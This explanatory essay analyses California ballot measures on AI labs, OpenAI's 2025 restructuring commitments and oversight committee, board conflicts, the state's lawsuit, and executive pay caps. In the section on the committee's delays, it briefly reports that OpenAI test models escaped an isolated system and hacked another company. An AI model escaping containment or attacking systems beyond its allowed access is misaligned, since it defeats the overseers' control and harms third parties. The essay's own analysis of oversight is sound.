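A lab that had made an agreement with the attorney general about its conversion could not change that agreement without the attorney general's consent, the oversight board's approval and a court order. The nonprofit would also need a court's permission to give up or weaken its control of the company. The judge would have to find that the change was consistent with the mission and in the public interest, and that either charity received fair value or the company paid a penalty. These provisions would remove most of the doubt about whether a charity in OpenAI's position has to go to court first.

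One provision could seriously weaken the oversight the measure is meant to strengthen. The nonprofit would have to give the state board 60 days' notice before it appointed or removed a director of the company or used a veto. The text has no exception for emergencies, and the state board could add another 60 days. So if the nonprofit's directors learned that the company was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to wait two months to veto the release. The state board could order a halt itself, but the order would expire after ten days unless the board went to court.

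#### Private suits

Almost anyone could sue to enforce the measure. It names California residents, donors, current and former employees, organisations with a related mission, and anyone who would benefit if the lab kept its promises, which includes everyone when the promise is to benefit humanity. Plaintiffs would have to give the state 60 days' notice before suing, and could not go ahead if the state was already pursuing the same violation or if the suit would interfere with an investigation.

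Plaintiffs who won would receive their lawyers' fees and between 25% and 50% of the money collected. This would make it worthwhile to sue on a charity's behalf, but it would also attract people mainly interested in the money and rivals wanting to tie up a competitor in court. A lab that won could recover its costs only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. A narrower rule that let only employees and donors sue would reduce these problems while still allowing suits by the people most likely to know about a violation.

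If the measure covered the lab in the example, which expects $2 billion from a new model after an alarming virus test, the lab would need the oversight board's permission to release the model. The board would normally have 90 days to decide. Safety staff could report the test confidentially or sue. If the lab released the model without permission, it could be fined up to $10 million and lose whatever it had earned from the violation, which would matter far more than the fine.

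#### The recapture fee

The largest penalty is a "charitable asset recapture fee". A lab would owe it if it gave up nonprofit control without a court's approval, seriously breached its agreement and failed to fix the breach, evaded the law, or went a year without its certificate after having it revoked. The fee would equal at least the market value of all the shares the nonprofit received in the conversion, plus the value of its control. For OpenAI, the shares alone would be worth about $200 billion.

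The money would go to a state fund that could spend it only on the original charitable mission. If the Foundation paid, it would hand its endowment to the state because of something the company might have done. If the company paid, it would have to raise cash equal to nearly a quarter of its valuation. The fee would also be the same for a single serious breach as for a complete abandonment of the mission. Officials might well hesitate to impose it, and a smaller penalty that grew with the harm would be a more believable threat.

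It is also doubtful that the fee could apply to OpenAI. Under the text, a lab agrees to pay the fee when the attorney general approves its conversion, but OpenAI had completed its restructuring before Ramarao filed the measure. The drafters wanted the rules to cover companies with existing agreements, but they seem to have foreseen a challenge, because the measure would still apply to future conversions if a court refused to apply it to past ones.

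### Initiative 25-0033

Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat-chartering business, filed Initiative 25-0033 on the same day as Ramarao's. It would have created a seven-member commission to regulate AI companies with nonprofit or public-benefit status. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on budgets, describes the proposal in *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). Each company would have written a plan showing how it would keep its promises to the public, make its systems safe and avoid concentrating power. The commission would have compared the plans, held an annual public competition for better ideas, and decided whether to approve each plan. It could also have inspected companies and issued binding orders. Companies would have needed its permission before substantially expanding what their systems could do.

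The companies would have paid for the commission through a yearly levy of 1% to 2% of their gross revenue from California. Penalties would have started at 5% of a company's annual gross revenue and risen to as much as 100% if it failed to correct a violation in time. A lab with revenue of $30 billion, including $3 billion from California, would have paid a levy of $30 million to $60 million a year. A first violation could have cost it $1.5 billion, and one left uncorrected for long enough could have cost the full $30 billion. Executives who knowingly broke the rules would have risked penalties of $10 million per violation, and some deliberate violations would have carried up to five years in prison.

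Official descriptions of the measure differ on which companies it would have covered. California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), the title and summary for voters, describes it as applying to AI companies incorporated as public-benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law". Read literally, this would have excluded OpenAI Group and Anthropic, which are Delaware PBCs. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a test based on spending on computing, a connection to California, and public-benefit or nonprofit status. That test could easily include both companies and seems closer to the measure's evident aim.

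The state cleared 25-0033 for signature gathering on 4 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it on 26 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. OpenAI had asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate Oldham's connections to the technology industry, and had questioned whether he was linked to the Coalition behind Ramarao's measure. Oldham said he had never heard of the Coalition, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic said it was not associated with his measures and opposed them.

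### Avoiding the rules by choosing another form or another state

A lab could avoid 25-0033 by being an ordinary company. If two new labs trained equally powerful models, and one was a PBC and the other an ordinary company, only the PBC would have to pay the levy, submit its plan and wait for permission before each big advance. It would get very little in return for being a PBC, since an ordinary company is also free to spend money on safety. Good lawyers would tell almost any founder to choose the ordinary form, and an existing PBC could usually switch to it.

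Ramarao's measure is much harder for an existing lab to escape, because its duties follow the charity's assets. A company that bought the assets would have to accept the duties, and anyone who helped a lab evade them could be liable for the recapture fee. Moving the headquarters to Texas would not by itself trigger the fee or free the lab from its duties. The lab would keep its legal connection to California as long as it earned more than $10 million a year there, and it would owe the fee if it cut that connection without making other approved arrangements.

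But the measure could discourage founders from starting new labs as charities, because any generous public statement they made might become a legal duty, interpreted by a board created later. They could respond by promising less or by starting an ordinary company instead.

This might not be a great loss to the public. Donors and staff might give money or accept lower pay because of a lab's promise, so they are better off without a promise the lab can easily abandon. If the law enforced such promises, fewer labs would make them, but those that did would be more credible. However, both 25-0032 and 25-0033 would require much more than keeping a promise. A founder might accept independent directors and a ban on giving up nonprofit control, yet refuse to seek a state board's permission before training each new model. A law with only the first two rules would drive away fewer sincere founders.

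Oldham's other measure, 25-0034, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have covered large frontier developers of any legal form. A company would have qualified if it controlled a sufficiently capable system, met two of six size tests, and either did most of its frontier research in California or had at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. The size tests included a valuation above $10 billion and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. Google and Meta would almost certainly have been covered alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of them could have gained by choosing a different legal form.

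The measure required these companies to reduce five kinds of harm: lost jobs, physical dangers, loss of human control over AI, damage to democracy and concentration of power. To avoid punishing careful companies, it let the commission delay a company's next advance only if that company's protections were inadequate and a certified competitor had already shown that better ones were practical. The commission could not delay the whole industry, and no delay could last more than 180 days.

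A company could still have escaped 25-0034 by moving most of its researchers out of California. It would have had to give 90 days' notice before moving its main research operations, but could then have kept selling to Californians. Moving a large research staff is expensive, though, and some of the best people might refuse to go. Changing a company's legal form costs much less, so 25-0034 would have been harder to avoid than a measure that companies could escape that way.

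It solved that problem by imposing duties unrelated to what a company had promised. A lab that had abandoned its charitable purpose would have had the same obligations as one that had kept it. Oldham withdrew this measure too on 26 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

### Cost and legal doubts

The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed all three initiatives in January 2026. It expected Ramarao's measure to cost the state between a few million and tens of millions of dollars a year, but warned in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) that the cost could reach the low hundreds of millions. The cost would depend largely on how many organisations the measure covered and how often members of the public sued. The office expected each of Oldham's measures to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees and penalties would generally pay for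 all three, though the state might have to advance some money at the start. These sums are small compared with a leading lab's revenue, but if OpenAI's two organisations were almost the only ones Ramarao's measure covered, they would bear nearly all of its cost.

The office also wrote that it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of Ramarao's measure, and its estimates for Oldham's measures depended on how much of them the courts upheld. The provisions that would change the terms of a completed conversion look especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because the US Constitution gives some protection to existing contracts and property.

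The office wrote in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that companies might change their research or investment in California in response to the new rules, which could affect the state's tax revenue. It called the outcome uncertain and did not predict that companies would leave. It gave the same warning about the two measures tied to charitable or public-benefit status, so it did not treat the measure that covered every large developer as safer for the state's economy.

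### Should lawmakers rely on these forms at all?

There is a case for leaving corporate form out of AI regulation. A model that helps someone make a virus is equally dangerous whether a charity, a PBC or an ordinary company trained it. Special structures also depend on directors who can stand up to colleagues, investors and staff, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman shows how hard that is. If legislators believe a public-benefit structure will keep a lab safe, they may put off writing direct safety rules. Requiring every frontier lab to become a PBC would end the incentive to choose the ordinary form but achieve little else, because the balancing duty is easy to satisfy.

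This is a strong argument against using legal form as a substitute for safety law. California already requires large frontier developers of every legal form to publish safety frameworks, and rules like that deal with dangerous models better than a fight over what "benefit humanity" means. The argument is weaker against enforcing missions, because a safety law cannot return a charity's assets to their purpose and does not address whether a lab keeps the promises that won it donations and staff. Some parts of Ramarao's measure would help enforce missions, especially the independent directors, the court approval required before a nonprofit gives up control, and the right of employees to sue. Legislators could adopt those parts without having a state board approve each new model.

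## How OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two attorneys general have worked

OpenAI has had some of the duties these proposals describe since October 2025, when it made its restructuring agreements with California and Delaware. The agreements are the fullest trial so far of a binding mission at an AI lab. They put the mission ahead of profit, but only on safety and security, and they let a committee of the OpenAI Foundation stop the company from releasing a model.

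### The dispute before the deal

In April 2025 the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who included former OpenAI staff, wrote to attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. They defended OpenAI's 2019 structure, which capped profits and put the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit was also supposed to decide what happened to AGI once OpenAI had built it. In its charter, OpenAI had promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead.

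OpenAI agreed in early May to keep its nonprofit in control, but it did not accept that its plans had been unlawful. In a 15 May letter to Bonta about a petition from its critics, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" and that it was and would remain fully compliant with the law. If OpenAI was right, the concessions it made that October went beyond what charity law required, but if its critics were right, the attorneys general excused it from part of what it already owed the public.

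### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" on much the same terms the next day. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum lists no penalties, so a judge would have to choose the remedy for a breach. It gives the public no right to sue. The attorneys general are supposed to act for the public, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries Jennings represents as "all of humanity".

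The most important term requires the directors of OpenAI Group, the operating company, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI also had to put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. On all other matters, the directors have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation.

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that other shareholders can remove them too. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% stake against removing a director whom the other shareholders considered too cautious, they would need about nine-tenths of all the other shares.

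The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. In the earlier example of the lab with an alarming virus test, this committee could give the safety staff the four months they wanted, and the $2 billion in expected sales would not be a lawful reason to refuse.

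The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which an ordinary Delaware PBC need not do. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

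The memorandum does not define "safety and security". A dangerous test result clearly qualifies, but a decision to lobby against a safety law might not. A board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company detail the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant part of the contract, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had published neither.

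The Foundation could also give up its control. Its power to appoint directors lasts only as long as it keeps its special shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to keep them. Bonta would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a change of control or a new mission for the company. He would have no veto and would have to argue in court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties. Ramarao's ballot measure would have required the Foundation to get a judge's permission first.

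### What the public lost

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with OpenAI's first plan and with the result. It called the result a substantial improvement on the plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The main differences are these:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions |
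| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Ceiling on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No, apart from its safety powers and its power over the board |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |

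The loss of the profit cap matters most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. The nonprofit used to be entitled to every dollar above the cap. Now the Foundation gets about a quarter, plus whatever its warrant for extra stock is worth. OpenAI says the stock and warrant together should make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. That could well be true, and if OpenAI grows less, the Foundation is probably better off than before, since reports in 2023 put its old stake at only about 2%. But OpenAI has not published the full terms of the warrant or the final details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much the public gave up.

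Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises tenfold, gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution, even though its committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary. Under the better reading of the mission-only rule, directors cannot justify seeking profit by arguing that a richer Foundation can do more good. The rule forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is itself a stockholder. No court has ruled on whether this reading is correct.

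The loss of nonprofit control over AGI is harder to value. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that nobody should sell it. Microsoft's rights no longer have that exception. The Foundation can still block a dangerous system, but it has no general right to keep a safe and very profitable one out of commercial use.

### The committee's two delays

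When the agreements came out, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the company. Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back.

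This is evidence that the committee can slow OpenAI down, and Not For Private Gain (2026) counts the power to require delays among the commitments that OpenAI has kept. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The delays may also have come before the agreements of October 2025, because the committee already existed then. OpenAI's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

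In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated system and hacked another company, which raised the question of whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company also paused some of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, until the work met stricter security requirements. The pause must have been expensive, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but the committee's part in the decision is not public.

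OpenAI's written safety policy has not kept up with its new structure. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it promised to review the framework at least once a year. In September 2026 the framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also did not specify safeguards for models with the most dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI had by then put Astra in that category for hacking. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the policy. Not For Private Gain replied that such a policy is supposed to be ready before an incident.

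### A committee without visible staff

The campaign's September 2026 review found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive. The committee's members, who are part-time directors, are supposed to check the safety work of a company with thousands of employees.

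Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently at the trial. He testified that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". This division makes some sense, because the people who built a new model understand it best, and a second research team at the Foundation would be expensive and always a little behind. The company's staff may also help the committee in ways OpenAI has not disclosed.

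However, a committee that relies entirely on the company's staff will mostly hear about the problems they choose to report. Five or ten experienced people with access to test results could prevent this, without a second research team, by reading the raw data, interviewing researchers, and telling the directors which questions to ask. The Foundation is already entitled to reasonable help of this kind for free, and its own board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors have either not asked for them or not insisted.

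### Directors who sit on both boards

At the time of the September review, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI did this about seven weeks early, on 9 September, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there. California's memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on that board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is harsh about nearly everything else, accepts that the appointment met the requirement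 but also suggests that it was a public relations move.

Christiano seems unlikely to keep quiet as a board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", so he was not asking anyone to trust the company because he had joined it. He is also a member of the Safety and Security Committee, where his expertise should be most useful.

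Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also serve on the company's board, which weakens the Foundation's main power, removing company directors. If the company's board released a dangerous model to please investors, the Foundation's board would be expected to remove the directors responsible, and nine of its members would have to vote on whether to dismiss themselves. The agreements require directors with two roles to attend yearly training on their separate duties. Training may help an honest director who is unsure which role applies, but it does nothing about a conflict of interest.

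According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in September also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for instance, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreements, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in it.

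The memorandum's wording gives OpenAI a defence. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that might compromise their judgement. But the company's own board decides which relationships might do so. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board could conclude in good faith that it has an independent majority. Shared directors also know the business well, which makes them harder for managers to mislead. A better rule would let someone outside the company decide who is independent. Ramarao's measure was too strict because it disqualified anyone who owned a single share.

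### What outsiders can check

Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the agreements. It confirmed that OpenAI had kept five, such as publishing its charter and staying in San Francisco. It presumed that OpenAI had kept eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as possibly broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation resources, and the independent majority on the company's board. It rated one as partly kept and one as uncertain. The last two were not yet due: the second Foundation-only director and the annual report.

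The reviewers have long opposed the restructuring and would probably have publicised any clear breach they found, so it is mildly reassuring that they found none. But most of the important commitments concern private meetings, private contracts and directors' reasons for their decisions, so a breach of the mission-only rule could easily leave no public trace.

The annual report should have made this easier. No report had come out by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. OpenAI could say that it is not late, because the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first, so publication before the end of 2026 might be enough. Even a punctual report could be of little use, because it only has to demonstrate progress towards the mission, which a company could do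 by describing its products and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain has asked for details of each delay that the committee required, the committee's staff and money, and how it learned of safety incidents.

OpenAI has also opened itself to outside scrutiny that the memorandum does not require. In November 2026 it began letting four outside organisations work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors could learn much more than an annual report would reveal, but OpenAI could presumably cancel the programme without breaking its promises to California.

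### California goes to court

When Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He later subpoenaed OpenAI for information (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and on 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company. In a newsletter that week, he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

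Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate protection. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting AI agents that disobey instructions, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The court has not yet decided the case.

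In his newsletter, Bonta nearly accuses OpenAI of breaking the mission-only rule, since directors who put growth ahead of safety would violate it. But the first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two other legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could have used against a company with no charitable mission.

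A plausible reason for this choice is that a breach of the mission-only rule would be harder to prove. Bonta would have to show what the directors were thinking about when they made a decision, and if they never discussed the tests that went wrong, there might be no decision for a court to examine. Comparing a company's public statements about its safeguards with the safeguards it actually had is much easier. The memorandum preserves all of Bonta's other rights, so the agreements did not stop him from bringing this case, and he may still bring another for breach of the memorandum itself.

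### What better wording could add

The agreements have already done some good. They kept the Foundation in control of the company's board, preserved a committee that can delay models, and brought a well-known critic of the industry onto that committee. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had none of these powers. The agreements' weakness so far is that the people who can enforce the mission may lack the staff, information or independence to do so.

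A future agreement could fix some of these problems fairly easily. It could guarantee the committee a budget and full-time staff whom the company cannot dismiss. It could also require a short public notice, without sensitive technical details, whenever the committee delays a model, and set a due date and required contents for the annual report. The most valuable change would be for most of the Foundation's directors to have no seat on the company's board. Two of the 11 directors meet that condition, and a majority would require six.

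Even then, independent directors would need to resist pressure from investors and staff who could lose a lot of money. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 failed to do this.

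## What a pay cap would limit, and the argument for one

Independent directors would find it easier to stand up to a lab's executives if those executives had less to gain from rapid growth. A pay cap is one way to reduce what they stand to gain. But executives can get rich in several ways, and most caps would block only some of them.

### Limits on salary, total pay, pay ratios and public money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025. Much of it was stock and options, and by October 2026 his annual salary had recently doubled to $1.4 million, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* (2026). A $1 million cap on salary alone would reduce his salary by $400,000 a year, but Anthropic could make up the difference in stock. A $1 million cap on total pay, including shares, bonuses and perks, would have cut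 his 2025 package by $17 million.

Another kind of limit compares the top earner's pay with that of ordinary staff. San Francisco taxes certain large businesses whose highest-paid manager earns more than 100 times the median pay of their employees in the city, according to the Ballot Simplification Committee's *Increases to Business Tax Based on Comparison of Top Executive's Pay* (2026). The tax rate rises with the ratio, but a company that pays the tax may set any salary. In June 2026 the city's voters rejected a measure that would have increased the tax significantly, with 53.64% against it in the count reported by Fox Business in *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*.

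A pay ratio is a weak limit at an AI lab because ordinary staff are also very well paid. An $18 million package would avoid the San Francisco tax at any company whose median worker in the city earned more than $180,000. A lab could also lower its ratio without cutting its chief executive's pay by contracting out cleaning and catering.

Some limits apply only to public money. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, let a grant cover at most about $225,000 of anyone's salary, but a university could add any amount from other funds. A rule like this would barely affect a frontier lab, which gets most of its money from investors and customers.

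None of the AI bills and ballot measures described earlier caps pay, and no published proposal for AI labs seems to give a figure for a cap. Ramarao's measure sets a rate of pay only for the members of its oversight board, who would earn a Superior Court judge's daily salary for each day they worked.

### What existing law requires

American tax law sets no fixed ceiling on nonprofit pay, but Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code penalises char
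insiders who receive more than "reasonable" pay. The regulations define this as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances, and they allow comparisons with for-profit companies. Amodei's $18 million put him in the middle ranks of top executives at major technology firms, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. A nonprofit lab could probably have paid its own chief executive that much and defended it as reasonable.

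If directors with no conflict of interest approve pay in advance, use data on comparable jobs and promptly record their reasons, tax authorities must presume the pay is reasonable unless they can show otherwise.

The penalty falls mainly on the person who was overpaid. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $8 million when $5 million would have been reasonable. The executive owes a tax of 25% of the extra $3 million, which is $750,000, and has to return the $3 million with interest. An executive who does not return it in time owes a further tax of 200%, or $6 million. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe a smaller tax too.

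Under Section 4960, which Congress added in 2017, a tax-exempt employer owes a 21% tax on pay above $1 million. The tax originally covered an organisation's five highest earners and anyone who had been one of them in an earlier year, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026. Pay for medical work is exempt. A charity that pays someone $3 million owes $420,000 on the extra $2 million. This makes high pay more expensive, but a lab that badly wants a particular executive can still choose to pay the tax.

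California also requires a nonprofit's board to approve the pay of its chief executive and chief financial officer as "just and reasonable", but again sets no fixed limit. The rule appears in the text of a measure on health clinics in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*.

These rules do not apply to a standalone PBC, such as Anthropic, because it is neither a charity nor tax-exempt. Its board sets pay as an ordinary company's board does, and shareholders who sue over pay they consider excessive rarely win. Under section 162(m) of the tax code, a company with publicly traded shares can pay a top executive more than $1 million a year, but it cannot deduct the excess from its taxable profit.

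OpenAI is a harder case. Pay from a company the charity controls can count under both sections 4958 and 4960, and the regulations define control as owning more than half of the company's stock, by votes or by value. The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group by value but appoints all its directors, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that amounts to control.

### California's $450,000 cap for healthcare executives

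A recent proposal for hospitals illustrates what a pay cap would have to specify. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, sponsored a California ballot initiative in 2026 to limit executives' and managers' total pay to $450,000 a year. The limit would have risen each year by 3.5% or the rate of inflation, whichever was lower, according to Ballotpedia's *California initiative to limit compensation for healthcare executives qualifies for the ballot* (2026). Its real value would have fallen whenever inflation exceeded 3.5%.

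The drafters closed most of the obvious loopholes by counting not just salary and bonuses but also stock options and awards, severance, housing, company cars, the use of corporate aircraft and the market value of loans. They left out employers' contributions to health and disability insurance. The cap applied to private hospitals and physician groups, both for-profit and nonprofit, and to hospitals owned by special local districts. It exempted physician groups with fewer than 25 employees and county hospitals.

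Employers would have had to report every executive, manager or administrator who received more than the limit, and both taxpayers and the attorney general could have sued to enforce it, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). A nonprofit that broke the rule could have lost its tax exemption or been required to accept the attorney general's representative on its board. A for-profit company would have risked only a fine, with a maximum of $100,000 to $200,000 per violation.

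That fine would be far too small to deter an AI lab. If a year's pay counted as one violation, a PBC could give its chief executive $18 million, and the $200,000 fine would add about 1% to the cost. The PBC would also have no tax exemption to lose. A cap for labs would need a penalty that grew with the excess, such as a fine of twice the amount above the limit.

The initiative qualified for the November ballot on 12 May 2026, after the union submitted more than a million signatures. Six weeks later the union withdrew it in a deal with the California Hospital Association. In return, the hospitals withdrew their own initiative, which would have required healthcare unions to get their members' approval before spending money on ballot measures, as Ballotpedia (2026) reported. The California Hospital Association's *Ballot Initiatives* page lists the state's federation of labour unions as another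 party to the agreement.

The union's 2014 version would have limited pay at nonprofit hospitals to the salary and expense allowance of the President of the United States, a total of $450,000. The 2026 figure probably has the same origin. The union withdrew the 2014 version after a deal with the hospitals and dropped another in 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *California Limit Compensation of Healthcare Executives Initiative (2026)*, so Californians have never voted on the cap. The union seems to have valued it at least partly as a bargaining chip. A president's pay is also a poor guide to what it costs to hire someone to run a hospital or an AI lab.

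### Why donors might want a cap

The argument for a cap at a mission-bound lab starts with Hansmann's explanation of why people trust nonprofits. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) gives the example of a donor who pays a charity to feed hungry people overseas and will never see whether the food arrives. If the charity had owners, they could deliver less food and keep the difference.

The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from distributing its surplus to insiders, but it allows reasonable salaries, so some of the surplus can still reach them as pay. A cap would limit this with a number that any donor could check, whereas the test of reasonableness depends on comparisons that the board selects. These comparisons are a particular problem in AI because when commercial labs raise their executives' pay, the amount a charity may call reasonable also rises, even though its donors'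 wishes have not changed.

The money saved by a pay cap would hardly matter to a frontier lab, since even $18 million is very little next to the billions it spends on computing. The case for a cap therefore depends on whether it would change how executives behave or who takes the job.

### How weaker incentives could protect safety work

In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explained how a weaker profit motive can protect quality. In their model, customers pay before they can judge what they are getting, and the person in charge then decides how good to make it. An owner who cuts quality keeps every dollar saved. A nonprofit manager can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office, a lighter workload or a bigger staff. Because perks are worth less to the manager than cash, the manager has less reason to cut quality.

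The people in the model also care about quality for its own sake. An owner will spend up to *b* on a small improvement, where *b* is what the improvement is personally worth to the owner. A nonprofit manager who values quality equally will spend up to *b*/*d*, where *d* is what a dollar of perks is worth to the manager. If *d* is 20 cents, the manager will spend up to five times as much as the owner, because each dollar of the nonprofit's money feels like 20 cents to the manager.

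Imagine that a lab could save $100 million by cutting its safety testing after customers have signed their contracts. The person in charge would dislike doing this about as much as losing $40 million of their own money. An owner gains $100 million and makes the cut. A nonprofit manager gains perks worth $20 million and keeps the testing. If a pay cap also covered perks and reduced their value to 5 cents on the dollar, the temptation would be weaker still:

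| Who decides | Personal gain from saving $100 million | Saving large enough to tempt them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who keeps every dollar | $100 million | Over $40 million |
| Nonprofit manager, with perks worth 20 cents on the dollar | $20 million | Over $200 million |
| Nonprofit manager under a strict cap, with perks worth 5 cents | $5 million | Over $800 million |

Customers who understand this should be willing to pay a nonprofit more. Glaeser and Shleifer show that even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form for that reason. If the founder could later convert the nonprofit into a company, customers would have no reason to rely on the weaker incentive, and so no reason to pay more for it.

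The numbers in the example are invented, but they show how a simple cap can miss an executive's incentive to let the lab cut corners. In this model, how much the executive's pay changes when the lab does so matters much more than the size of the pay. A flat salary of $10 million gives no reward for cancelling a safety test, but a $300,000 salary with a $100,000 bonus for releasing a model on time does, and it would be legal under a $450,000 cap. Proponents should therefore worry more about shares and bonuses than about large salaries.

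Weak incentives also have a drawback, since a manager who gains little from savings has little reason to stop real waste. Besides money, people who run AI labs are tempted by the fame and influence that go to the first lab to release a remarkable model, and no pay cap can limit those.

### Whether lower pay attracts more committed managers

Femida Handy and Eliakim Katz argued in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (1998) that a nonprofit can attract more committed managers by paying less, because people who do not care about the cause will go elsewhere. Donors who see this can trust the managers more.

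Suppose two equally able people could each earn $5 million a year at an ordinary company. One values working for the lab's mission as much as an extra $3 million a year, and the other cares only about money. If the lab offers $6 million, both will apply, and it may not be able to tell them apart. If it offers $3 million, only the committed candidate will apply, since the job is worth $6 million to that person. If it offers $450,000, neither will apply, because the job is worth only $3.45 million even to the committed candidate.

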